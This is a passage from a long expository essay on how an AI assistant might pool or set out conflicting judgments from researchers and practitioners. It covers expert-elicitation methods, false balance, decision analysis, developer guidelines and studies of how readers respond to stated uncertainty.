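To check the method on new questions, the team set the weights using 80 percent of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the rest. These weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The improvement came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were slightly better calibrated. Cooke was evaluating his own method, and the team scored the results with the same product of calibration and information that sets the weights. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) used a different measure and found that a rival method did about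 as well as Cooke's across 45 earlier studies.

Cooke and colleagues also checked whether the experts differed in skill or had just been lucky. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration should have been higher than 95 percent of the shuffled panels' in two or three studies, but it was in 20.

A simpler improvement is to ask people how uncertain they are. When 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, their best guesses averaged 533, but the true number was 200. Pooling each person's whole range of uncertainty gave a middle estimate close to 200, even with equal weights. Across all the studies, the errors from averaging best guesses were typically 1.46 times as large as those from pooling with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those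 from pooling with tested weights. Most of the gain therefore came from using people's uncertainty rather than the weights.

Averaging the ends of people's ranges is a mistake. If one person is fairly sure that a number lies between 0 and 1 and another that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a range both think is probably wrong.

### Why practitioners might fail the test

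These studies do not compare practitioners with researchers, but the test's design gives reason to expect some skilled practitioners to do badly. A researcher might write a seed question about the national rate of falls per 1,000 patient-days. A nurse who knows which patients on her ward are likely to fall has probably never thought in those units. Hanea and Nane warn that unfamiliar framing makes a question much harder to answer.

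People without statistical training also misstate their uncertainty. Someone who thinks a problem is very rare may give 0 percent as their lowest number, which would mean a 1 in 20 chance that the rate is below zero. Hanea and Nane see no reason to think people who do well on one kind of task will do well on another. The nurse may have scored low only because she is bad at giving percentiles for national statistics.

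A fairer test would use questions from her own work, such as how many of the next twenty patients on her ward will need help to stand. If her ranges were still far too narrow, that would be a good reason to give her estimates less weight. Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels, each with its own seed questions, for problems that involve several disciplines.

An assistant can't ask seed questions of the people who wrote the articles and forum posts it finds, so it could use Cooke's method only if someone had already tested those writers or recorded enough of their predictions.

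### Finding a minority that knows better

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method that needs no test questions. They asked people to answer a question and to predict how many others would give each answer. The method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but many people think so because it is a large, famous city. Suppose 65 out of 100 people say yes, and predict on average that 85 percent will agree with them. The other 35 know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they know that many people get this wrong, so they predict that 75 percent will say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.65 × 85 + 0.35 × 75 = 81.5 percent. Only 65 percent say yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular and is the method's answer.

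The method works because people who know the right answer often know the popular wrong one too, while the majority doesn't expect disagreement. It might also pick out a few nurses who had noticed an early sign of infection that the textbooks left out. In the original experiments, which included dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

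But the method can also select a wrong answer if the people who believe it know they are in the minority. Suppose 20 percent of people believe a false rumour about a vaccine and correctly predict that 20 percent will share their belief. If everyone else predicts 5 percent, the average prediction is 8 percent, so the rumour is surprisingly popular and the method selects it. The method also requires each person to predict how others will answer, and forum posts and journal articles rarely include such predictions.

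### Discussion instead of a formula

People can also reach a combined judgment by exchanging views. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, panel members give their estimates and reasons anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary, and the members revise their estimates over several rounds. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, people first write down their own probabilities and then discuss them with a facilitator. The group then agrees on what an impartial observer who had heard the discussion would reasonably believe.

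A discussion can bring out the facts behind people's numbers, which a formula can't do because it uses only the numbers themselves. The nurses might mention that every patient who lost hearing was also taking a certain antibiotic, and both sides might then change their estimates.

A forceful or senior person can sway a group discussion. A surgeon, for example, might silence a patient without offering any evidence. Delphi's anonymity reduces this problem, but *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* objects that both committees and Delphi try to remove uncertainty by forcing people to agree. Cooke's method keeps the disagreement and uses it to set the width of the final range.

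### Counting the same evidence twice

When two sides have partly relied on the same evidence, none of the simple pooling methods gives the right answer. Suppose specialists and nurses both start at even odds on whether a drug damages hearing. Both have read the same trial, which triples the odds. The specialists also have a laboratory study that doubles their odds, and the nurses have ward records that double theirs. Each side ends up with odds of 6 to 1, or 86 percent.

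If the assistant multiplies the two sides' odds, it counts the trial twice and gets 36 to 1, or 97 percent. The logarithmic pool stays at 6 to 1, which gives the laboratory study and the ward records half the weight they should have. Counting each piece of evidence once gives 3 × 2 × 2, or 12 to 1, which is 92 percent.

The assistant can do this calculation only if it knows what each side's opinion is based on, so it should trace claims to their sources before pooling them. Dietrich and List note that the mathematics gets more complicated when some members of a larger group share evidence that others lack.

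### The three judges

Pooling yes-or-no answers can produce a contradiction even when each person's answers are consistent. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer money. They agree that the builder owes money only if there was a valid contract and the builder broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the builder break its terms? | Is the builder liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
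| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a builder is liable only if there was a valid contract and the builder broke it. Most judges on a court may find that the contract was valid, and most may find that the builder broke it, yet most may also find the builder not liable. The court would hold the builder liable if it voted on the two reasons, but not if it voted on the verdict. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this "discursive dilemma" is not limited to majority voting. No rule can always give consistent answers if it treats all the judges alike and decides every question from the pattern of votes in the same way.

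An assistant could make this mistake when it summarises sources point by point. Most of its sources might say that a trial showed a therapy to be safe, and most might say that the trial's patients were like the user. But if those two majorities only partly overlap, most of the sources might still deny that the trial shows the therapy is safe for the user.

Using probabilities avoids the contradiction. If each judge is certain, a linear pool gives a two-thirds chance that there was a valid contract, a two-thirds chance that the builder broke its terms and a one-third chance that both are true. These figures are consistent, but the contradiction returns if the assistant rounds each one to yes or no.

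### Panels of simulated experts

Developers can also have a language model play several experts and merge their answers. In an early version, described in *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (Do, Duong and colleagues, 2024), a model invented three experts suited to a question and answered as each of them. It then listed the points on which most of them agreed and those on which they conflicted, and resolved the conflicts using its own knowledge. After adding points that only one expert had made, it wrote a combined answer and chose the best from among that answer and the three experts' answers.

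The researchers tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. The version of ChatGPT they used gave truthful answers 68 percent of the time when asked directly and 89 percent with the three experts. When they merged ordinary repeated answers in the same way, it scored 72 or 78 percent, so the different roles seem to have helped.

However, the roles add no evidence. A model playing a nurse still has only what it learned from text, and the method doesn't ensure that any of the three experts is a practitioner. When the experts disagree, the model resolves the disagreement using the same training that produced all three answers.

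Newer systems copy more of the procedures that human panels use. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models play both the panel and the mediator. The mediator summarises the estimates and main arguments without saying who made them, and the panel then revises its answers. But when simulated panellists change their minds, the discussion may have little to do with it. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared two groups of simulated citizens, one that debated and one whose members never saw what anyone else wrote. In five of the six models tested, the two groups ended with nearly the same average opinions.

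Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, instead combined different companies' models using a simpler version of Cooke's weights. They used a fifth of the questions in an exam-style test as seed questions and gave more weight to models that had put high probabilities on the right answers. With a panel of three strong models, the choice of weights made little difference. With four more models of varying quality, the weighted panel answered 87.8 percent of the questions on the harder test correctly, compared with 84.2 percent for a majority vote.

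The best model in that panel, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 88.0 percent alone, so the panel did not improve accuracy. But the panel gave wrong answers with more than 70 percent confidence on only 1.8 percent of questions, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude. These tests have agreed answers, so the results don't show whether such weights would help in a dispute between researchers and patients.

Several answers from one model are even less like a panel. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, used this variation to find mistakes. They had models write five short biographies of the same person and kept mainly the details that appeared in several. This raised the share of true statements by up to 31 percent over a typical single answer, because invented details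 tend to vary between answers.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not reveal a mistake that it makes consistently. All the answers come from the same training, and Ghosh and colleagues note that post-training makes them more alike. If a model has learned from forum posts to repeat a false claim 80 percent of the time, about eighty out of a hundred answers will contain it. A hundred answers show more precisely than five how often the model repeats the claim, but they add no evidence about whether it is true.

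## When to give one answer and when to set out the sides

An assistant that has worked out a combined judgment still has to decide whether to give it or set out the differing views. It could tell a patient that a drug has about a 25 percent chance of damaging her hearing, or that specialists put the chance at 1 percent and nurses at 50 percent. A short answer is enough if she should do the same thing whichever group is right. Otherwise, she needs to know why they disagree.

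### Reasons to give a single answer

Combining several people's estimates usually improves accuracy, because their errors partly cancel out. Suppose patients wait ten weeks for an operation, and a researcher estimates four weeks while a ward clerk estimates fourteen. Their estimates are off by five weeks on average, but the midpoint, nine weeks, is off by only one. If both had guessed too high, by four and six weeks, the midpoint would be off by five, the same as their average error. The midpoint's error is never larger than the average error of the two estimates, though it can be larger than the error of the better one. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* adds that combining highly correlated sources is unlikely to help.

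People also have to act, often before the research is finished. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes the formal questioning of experts as one of the only ways to combine scientific knowledge when policy can't wait for conclusive evidence. According to *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, which covers forecasts of patient survival, decision-makers can sometimes study each expert's opinion separately. But the number of scenarios soon becomes a burden. Three two-sided disputes produce eight combinations, and ten produce 1,024.

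If the assistant doesn't combine the evidence, the user has to. The woman with chronic fatigue syndrome would have to weigh the PACE trial against the patient surveys. She has probably read none of them, and long reading may exhaust her. She might believe whichever side she read last. The assistant can at least compare how each side defined recovery and which patients each side left out.

A doctor who thinks a drug is risky but tells a patient only that opinions differ misleads her, even though the statement is true. Describing only the debate is a tempting way to avoid criticism, because someone who gives no view on the drug can't be wrong about it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, calls being deliberately vague to avoid controversy or keep someone happy "epistemic cowardice".

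A single answer can also be a range. *Assessment on the efficacy of methods 2 to 5 and method 7* describes how European food safety experts agreed on a range for the chance that heating pig by-products would cut the number of pathogens by a factor of 100,000. As in SHELF, they asked what an impartial observer would conclude.

### Reasons to keep the sides apart

A single figure can hide how much people disagree. When the specialists and nurses are split between 1 and 50 percent, the assistant reports the same 25 percent risk as it would if they had all agreed on that number. The split suggests that at least one group misunderstands the drug. *This Is What We Don't Know* treats the extent of experts' disagreement as itself information about uncertainty.

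Agreed figures can also be too precise. Granger Morgan points out in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that, for more than two decades, the margins of error on physicists' recommended values for the speed of light did not include the value they now consider best. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of specialists' opinions about two flame retardants, notes that experts often hold a wider range of views than consensus documents report.

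The philosopher John Beatty described in 2006 how a panel of American geneticists came to mask its disagreements when it advised on acceptable doses of radiation in the 1950s. The geneticists worried about their credibility, so they negotiated a position that they could endorse in public. Neither a reader nor an AI assistant that relies on such a statement can tell whether the group agreed about the evidence or only about what to publish.

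Morgan, an engineer who has spent much of his career questioning experts for policy studies, generally prefers to show the range of their judgments instead of combining them. He says that if experts have very different ideas of how something works, the combined result may not represent what any of them thinks. Suppose the specialists believe the drug damages hearing only at very high doses, while the nurses believe it does so in anyone with weak kidneys. A combined risk of 25 percent for everyone fits neither view and leaves out the most useful advice, which is to check both the dose and the patient's kidneys.

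The average also depends on who takes part. With five specialists and one nurse, it would be 9 percent instead of 25.5 on the same evidence. Morgan chooses experts to cover the main schools of thought, so he doesn't treat them as a representative sample. David Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments*, made the related objection that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right.

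Averaging can also distort later calculations. Suppose hearing damage rises with the square of the amount of drug that reaches the inner ear, and one side estimates that amount at 2 units and the other at 10. The average, 6, gives a damage score of 36, but scoring each estimate separately gives 4 and 100, which average 52. Morgan says analysts should definitely not combine experts' probabilities before using them in a calculation like this, where the result isn't proportional to the input.

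A verdict may also rest on an unstated value judgment. Someone who calls a drug "safe" at a risk of 1 percent has judged that risk acceptable, but whether it is acceptable depends on what the patient stands to gain. In the flame retardant study, the researchers heard an ethical argument for restricting the chemicals before anyone had proved them toxic. An average of the experts' toxicity estimates would have left that argument out.

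Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, argued in *Nature* in 2010 that advice on uncertain questions should be "plural and conditional". Advisers would set out the reasonable interpretations of the evidence and state which assumptions and values each recommendation depends on. That leaves more of the judgment to the person who has to live with the result. But a patient can still reject her doctor's opinion after hearing it, so respecting her right to decide doesn't require the doctor to withhold it.

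Morgan, Keith and Stirling were mainly concerned with advice on public policy. A government department has analysts who can repeat a calculation with each expert's figures, but a patient with a prescription usually has no one to do this. Morgan also wants to show the range of "responsible" judgments, so someone has to decide which ones are responsible, just as an assistant has to decide which sides to set out.

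### False balance

Setting out two sides can suggest that the evidence supports them about equally. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff showed in 2004 that newspapers had given this false impression about climate change. They examined several hundred articles that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it, although far more climate scientists held the first view.

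An assistant could make the same mistake with facilitated communication by writing one paragraph about facilitators who felt the typist's hand pull towards the letters and another about the experiments with different pictures. This would look fair, but the experiments explain why the facilitators were so convinced, while their conviction leaves the experimental results unexplained.

Some questions seem balanced because they mix facts with values. In a discussion of *On OpenAI's Model Spec* on the forum LessWrong, one contributor suggests that a model should separate the two. It could state the facts without hedging, then explain what they imply for people who prioritize different outcomes.

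But people can also use the charge of false balance against a minority that is right. Anyone who makes the charge assumes that someone has already worked out which side the evidence favours. In June 1986, an even-handed article on the Cumbrian sheep ban would have included the ecologists who doubted that upland soil would bind the caesium. An editor who went by the number of official statements might have left them out as a fringe view.

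### Whether the dispute changes the decision

An assistant can check whether a disagreement matters by working out what the user should do if each side is right. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, similarly suggests that when experts' judgments vary, it may be best to analyse the effect of each one separately.

Suppose the specialists' 1 percent and the nurses' 50 percent are the chances that the drug will damage this patient's hearing. She could prevent the damage by taking a less convenient drug, and the inconvenience costs her 1 unit. If p is the probability of damage and H is its cost, the first drug costs her pH on average. The precaution is therefore worthwhile when

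pH > 1, or p > 1/H.

The table shows the average cost of going without the precaution.

| Cost of hearing damage | If the specialists are right | If the nurses are right | What the two sides' figures favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 0.015 | 0.75 | Both favour the first drug |
| 20 units | 0.2 | 10 | Specialists' favours the first drug, nurses' the precaution |
| 200 units | 2 | 100 | Both favour the precaution |

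The two sides' figures lead to different choices only if the damage is between 2 and 100 times as bad as the precaution. If it is 200 times as bad, the assistant can recommend the other drug and mention the dispute in a sentence. If it is 20 times as bad, the patient needs to see why the estimates differ.

In the 20-unit case, the precaution is worthwhile if the risk is above 5 percent. The linear pool with equal weights gave 25.5 percent, which favours the precaution, but the logarithmic pool with two-thirds of the weight on the specialists gave 4.5 percent, which does not. If the assistant gave her only one merged figure, the choice of pooling method and weights would determine her decision without her knowing it.

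The assistant can still help her choose by comparing the costs of being wrong. If the specialists are right and she takes the precaution anyway, she loses 0.8 units on average, because she pays 1 instead of 0.2. If the nurses are right and she goes without it, she loses 9, because she pays 10 instead of 1. Let q be her confidence that the specialists are right. The two expected losses are equal when

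0.8q = 9(1 − q),

which gives q ≈ 0.92. She should therefore take the precaution unless she is more than about 92 percent sure of the specialists. This assumes that one of the two figures is correct, although the true risk could lie somewhere else.

How much harm hearing damage does depends on the patient. It might be 200 units for a violinist and only 1.5 for someone who is already nearly deaf, so an assistant may have to ask about the patient's life before it can tell whether the dispute matters. It also matters how well the precaution works. If it prevented less than half of the damage, then by the specialists' figure it would no longer be worth taking, even for the violinist.

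The woman considering graded exercise therapy has a harder choice, because avoiding the risk means giving up a possible benefit. In the PACE trial, about one more patient in ten improved with the therapy than without it. If she thinks a lasting relapse would be as bad as an improvement would be good, the therapy is worthwhile if it adds less than 10 percentage points to her risk of relapse. If she thinks a relapse would be ten times as bad, the limit is 1 percentage point. The trials are too imprecise to rule out an added risk of that size, and they provide almost no evidence about people too ill to attend a clinic, so the dispute may well change her decision.

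### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, says that on factual questions a model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should usually give the context without taking a stance, though it should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Where there are several significant views, it should present the best arguments for each and give the views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Where there is no valid opposing view, it should answer plainly instead of pretending to be neutral.

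OpenAI also ranks possible answers to a question, from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This discourages needless hedging, but it is unclear where an answer that only describes two sides belongs, because it can describe both accurately without saying whether the drug is harmful.

OpenAI revised these instructions in August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section on the models' capabilities and limits, but no change to how models should divide attention between views. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. So the assistant should not change its account of the facts just because the woman sounds hopeful about the therapy.

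A view's acceptance usually matches the evidence for it, but not always. Many surgeons kept operating on worn knees long after trials had found little or no benefit over sham surgery. An answer that weighted views by their acceptance among surgeons would have given the operation much more space than one that weighted them by evidence. OpenAI gives no rule for such cases and does not specify whose acceptance counts. NICE and many patients disagree with the leaders of the PACE trial about graded exercise, so acceptance itself is split. The woman's question is also only partly factual, because whether the therapy is "safe" depends on how much risk she will accept.

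Askell and colleagues want Claude's confidence to match the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies take a different position, and want it to disagree with experts when it has good reason. An assistant following these instructions in June 1986 could have questioned the government's three-week forecast for the Cumbrian sheep if it had known about upland soil.

They also want Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves, to be wary of promoting its own views, and to try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. For graded exercise, these aims can conflict. If the evidence supports a modest average benefit in mildly ill patients, calibration favours telling the user so, while wariness about promoting a view favours describing the debate. Deferring to official bodies wouldn't settle the matter, because NICE and Cochrane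 reach different conclusions. The assistant has to work out whether it has good grounds for a judgment, because a two-sided answer is honest if it has none but evasive if it has them and withholds the judgment.

Anthropic deliberately left much of this open. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules because rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw, though they accept that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, similarly observes that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, although it also gives examples and ranks priorities.

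*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes that the assistant should advise the user but leave the decision to them. The assistant would give a recommendation if the user asks for one and there is enough context. When the stakes are unusually high, it should point this out and ask whether the user needs more time, information or help. It should also suggest options the user has missed and state any disagreement openly. The author describes the proposal as a tentative first attempt.

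The author compared this behaviour with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in four invented scenarios, including one in which a chief executive is deciding whether to pause AI development. The models often began detailed analysis before they had enough context. In the graded exercise case, a better adviser would first ask how ill the woman is and whether her programme has fixed increases. It might then mention a personalised programme, or suggest that she and her therapist agree in advance on when to stop.

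These questions would improve her decision, but the proposal has no instructions for weighing a trial against patients' reports. An assistant could know everything about her situation and still not know how much to trust the surveys. The draft text especially encourages disagreement based on uncontroversial principles, such as the common good and proper process, but those principles don't help anyone work out whether exercise caused other patients' relapses.

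### One verdict for millions of people

Askell and colleagues warn that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so. They worry that people might come to depend too much on AI and hold more similar opinions.

Suppose 10,000 patients ask about a treatment, and every adviser has a 70 percent chance of being right. If each patient asks a different doctor and the doctors' mistakes are independent, about 7,000 patients will get good advice. If they all ask one assistant that gives everyone the same verdict, there is a 30 percent chance that all 10,000 will get bad advice. The expected number who get bad advice is 3,000 in both cases, but the assistant makes a much larger failure possible. Real doctors' mistakes are partly correlated, because many doctors read the same guidelines.

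Uniform advice could also make a mistake harder to discover. If everyone avoids a treatment because an assistant advised against it, nobody will have the experience that might show the advice was wrong. If everyone takes it, doctors will have no untreated patients for comparison.

An assistant also influences millions of people when it describes both sides. If it tells them all that a question is open, it gives them all the same opinion, and it misleads them if the evidence has settled the question. Families who asked about facilitated communication after the experiments needed to hear that the facilitators were writing the messages. Askell and colleagues want Claude to favour approaches that help people reason and weigh evidence well, but they don't want it to withhold its views or avoid calling claims false.

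People who agree about the evidence can also make different decisions. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best response for all of them. They use this exercise mainly for requests that might be harmful, but it suits medical questions too. If 1,000 people ask whether graded exercise is safe, some will have mild illness and others will be unable to leave their beds. Telling them all that it is "generally safe" might be fair advice for the first group but dangerous for the second. An assistant that explains how the evidence differs with severity would give everyone the same facts without steering them all towards the same choice.

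The argument from scale is therefore strongest where the evidence is weak, because a verdict is then more likely to be wrong and everyone who follows it will share the mistake. It is a poor reason to withhold a well-supported conclusion. Askell and colleagues accept that people can reasonably rely on an AI as they would on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, so long as their trust depends on how reliable the AI is. Users can judge its reliability more easily if it gives its reasons and says how confident it is.

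### A rule of thumb

None of these developers or researchers gives a complete rule for choosing between one answer and several. The table suggests a rule inferred from the arguments above, but nobody has tested it.

| Kind of dispute | Suggested answer |
|---|---|
| The sides are answering different questions, or one describes an average and the other particular cases | Answer each question separately, without presenting a debate |
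| One side relies on outdated evidence or has made a clear error | Give one answer and briefly explain the mistake |
| The sides disagree about the facts, but both sets of facts favour the same action | Give one recommendation and mention the disagreement |
| The facts in dispute change the decision, and the evidence favours one side | Give a judgment first, then the other side's best argument and what would change the judgment |
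| The facts in dispute change the decision, and the evidence doesn't favour either side | Set out both sides, why they differ and which mistake would cost the user more |
| The sides agree on the facts but have different values | State the facts once, then explain what follows from each set of values |

A single question can involve several of these disputes. If the woman asks about the PACE trial's recovery rates, the assistant can tell her plainly that they were much lower under the original definition. It can also say, with moderate confidence, that exercise therapy reduces fatigue a little on average among patients like those in the trials. If she is too ill to travel to a clinic, it should tell her that nobody knows her risk, and that she could start the therapy later but might not be able to undo a relapse. If she is well enough to have joined a trial, she still has to decide how much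 risk to accept for a one-in-ten chance of improvement.

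## How to word the answer

An assistant can reach a sound judgment about graded exercise therapy and still mislead the woman by wording it badly. White and colleagues wrote that safety studies "found no convincing evidence of harm", a phrase that *The PACE Trial’s GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* quotes to dispute it. A patient could easily take the phrase to mean that the therapy is safe, but it would be just as true if the studies had been too small to detect harm.

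### What the answer should contain

Someone who has to act on a disputed question may need six things from an answer:

- The conclusion: what the assistant advises, and exactly what the advice covers. "Turn down fixed increases in activity" is more useful than "be careful with exercise".
- Its confidence: how likely the conclusion is to be wrong. People will change their breakfast on weak evidence, but want something firmer before they give up a job.
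- Who disagrees, and on what ground: a patient who knows why her doctor might advise the opposite can ask the doctor a better question.
- What practical experience shows and doesn't show: this helps her take other patients' accounts seriously without assuming that the same will happen to her.
- What would change the conclusion: she can then tell whether a study in next month's news matters.
- What it means for her: the advice may depend on how ill she is, what else she could try and how much risk she will accept.

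The conclusion of an answer can often include an exception. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) describe asking the search assistant Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated. Perplexity strongly recommended vaccination for everyone, even though it found pages that disagreed. They contrast this with an answer that recommends vaccination in general and mentions exceptions such as severe allergies. The better answer doesn't need to present a debate, because the pages recommending the vaccine and those warning some people against it are all partly right.

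### How the IPCC words its confidence

Words such as "likely" and "confident" are of little use unless the writer and reader understand them the same way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has to keep their meanings consistent across hundreds of authors. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave those authors a common method.

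Under the guidance, each chapter's writing team rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The team separately rates agreement as low, medium or high. It then uses both ratings to judge its confidence in the finding, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. No formula determines the confidence level, but it should generally rise with both ratings. The team must also explain in the text how it reached its ratings, in what the guidance calls a traceable account.

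If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the writers give no confidence level and report only the ratings for evidence and agreement. If the evidence is overwhelming, they can state the finding as fact, with no qualifier.

Confidence is not a probability. When authors can estimate a probability, they use separate terms: "likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent, and "about as likely as not" between 33 and 66 percent. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

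An assistant could apply this method to two claims about graded exercise. It might rate the evidence that exercise therapy slightly reduces average fatigue as medium, because there are many trials but patients knew which treatment they got. With medium agreement among researchers, it could report medium confidence. The assistant should tell the woman that evidence on how often the therapy causes serious harm is limited and that agreement is low, rather than saying "it may or may not harm you", which could sound like a 50 percent risk.

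A 10 percent chance of dying sounds worse than a 90 percent chance of surviving, so Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest giving both figures. For example, by the PACE trial's original definition of improvement, 21 in 100 patients improved with graded exercise and 79 did not, while with specialist care alone 10 improved and 90 did not.

The method has a serious weakness for disputes between researchers and practitioners, because the guidance doesn't specify whose agreement counts. Its examples of evidence are "mechanistic understanding, theory, data, models, expert judgment", with no mention of what practitioners know. A panel of the scientists who planned the bentonite experiment in Cumbria, without the farmers who knew better, might well have recorded high agreement that fenced plots were a fair test.

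Even the experts' agreement can be misleading. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that members write down their own assessments before discussing them.

Including practitioners can create the opposite problem. In August 2021 NICE delayed its guideline on ME/CFS, saying it had considered both research and patients' testimony but had "not been able to produce a guideline that is supported by all". A patient could not tell from a single rating of "low agreement" whether researchers disagreed with one another or with patients. An assistant could avoid both problems by rating each group's agreement separately and explaining any gap. For example, it could write that researchers are divided over a therapy's benefits, while most patients who answered surveys reported bad outcomes.

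### How readers react to opposing views

Readers can misjudge how much experts disagree even when they have the exact figures. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, recruited 402 Americans online and showed each of them one statement about economics. Everyone saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also saw short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed.

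The panel was nearly united on two of the four statements. For instance, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. The panel was split on the other two, which concerned the minimum wage and the effect of automation on pay.

On statements with near-unanimous support, people who saw the two comments perceived much less agreement than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on statements that had divided the panel.

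Koehler also ran three experiments with film reviews, in which some people saw excerpts from the best and worst reviews of each film. The excerpts hardly changed their estimates of the critics' overall scores. In the last experiment, the average estimate for good films was 84.0 out of 100 with the excerpts and 88.9 without them. But people who saw the excerpts thought critics agreed much less, by about one standard deviation. Koehler suggests that readers may not adjust enough for how the comments were chosen.

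Other experiments on disagreement have had mixed results. Koehler cites work by Dixon, Clarke and colleagues, who found that balanced articles on the discredited link between vaccines and autism made experts seem less certain. Corbett and Durfee found in 2004 that mentioning studies with opposite results made science seem less certain, but that quoting a scientist who disagreed had no reliable effect. In 2012 Jensen and Hurley gave people pairs of conflicting news articles, which increased their uncertainty about one subject and reduced it about another. More recently, Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reported research showing that false balance can lead audiences to doubt the consensus on climate change.

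These results suggest that an assistant should avoid quoting one person from each side when the evidence is lopsided. Adding "most researchers disagree" may not correct the false impression of balance, since even exact percentages didn't correct it for Koehler's participants. He measured what participants thought the experts believed, not whether they then made good decisions, and he didn't test an answer that explains why the minority disagrees.

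### How readers react to uncertainty

Writers sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear losing readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments with 5,780 people, which suggest that this fear is exaggerated.

In one experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. Those who read about unemployment read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were out of work. Some saw only this figure, while others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A final group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the three subjects, average trust in the number on a seven-point scale was 4.5 for the figure alone, 4.3 with a range and 3.5 with the verbal statement. The difference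 between the figure alone and the range could easily have been due to chance.

The team then tested a range in a live story about unemployment on the BBC News website. The 1,531 participants saw a rate of 3.9 percent, an "estimated" 3.9 percent, or an estimated 3.9 percent with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain, but it did not reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. The word "estimated" had no clear effect on its own, so it may be too weak a warning. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) also describes a growing body of research in which openness about statistical uncertainty did not undermine credibility.

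The verbal statement didn't indicate how large the error might be, so these experiments don't show that numbers are always better than words. Readers also need help interpreting ranges. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the width of the unemployment range, people saw the figure as about equally uncertain, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with.

An assistant that gives Cochrane's range for the risk of a serious reaction to exercise therapy should add that the range is too wide to show whether the therapy is safe. If this makes the woman trust the evidence less, that is the right result, because the evidence on this point is weak.

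People may react differently to expressions of doubt from a machine than to those in official statistics, which come from named institutions. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the answers less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

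Explanations can make people trust an answer too much. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the answers included sources. The same year, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. People were better at telling whether an answer was right when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence. An assistant that explains a dispute at length should therefore state its doubts plainly and link to its sources.

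### Three answers to one question

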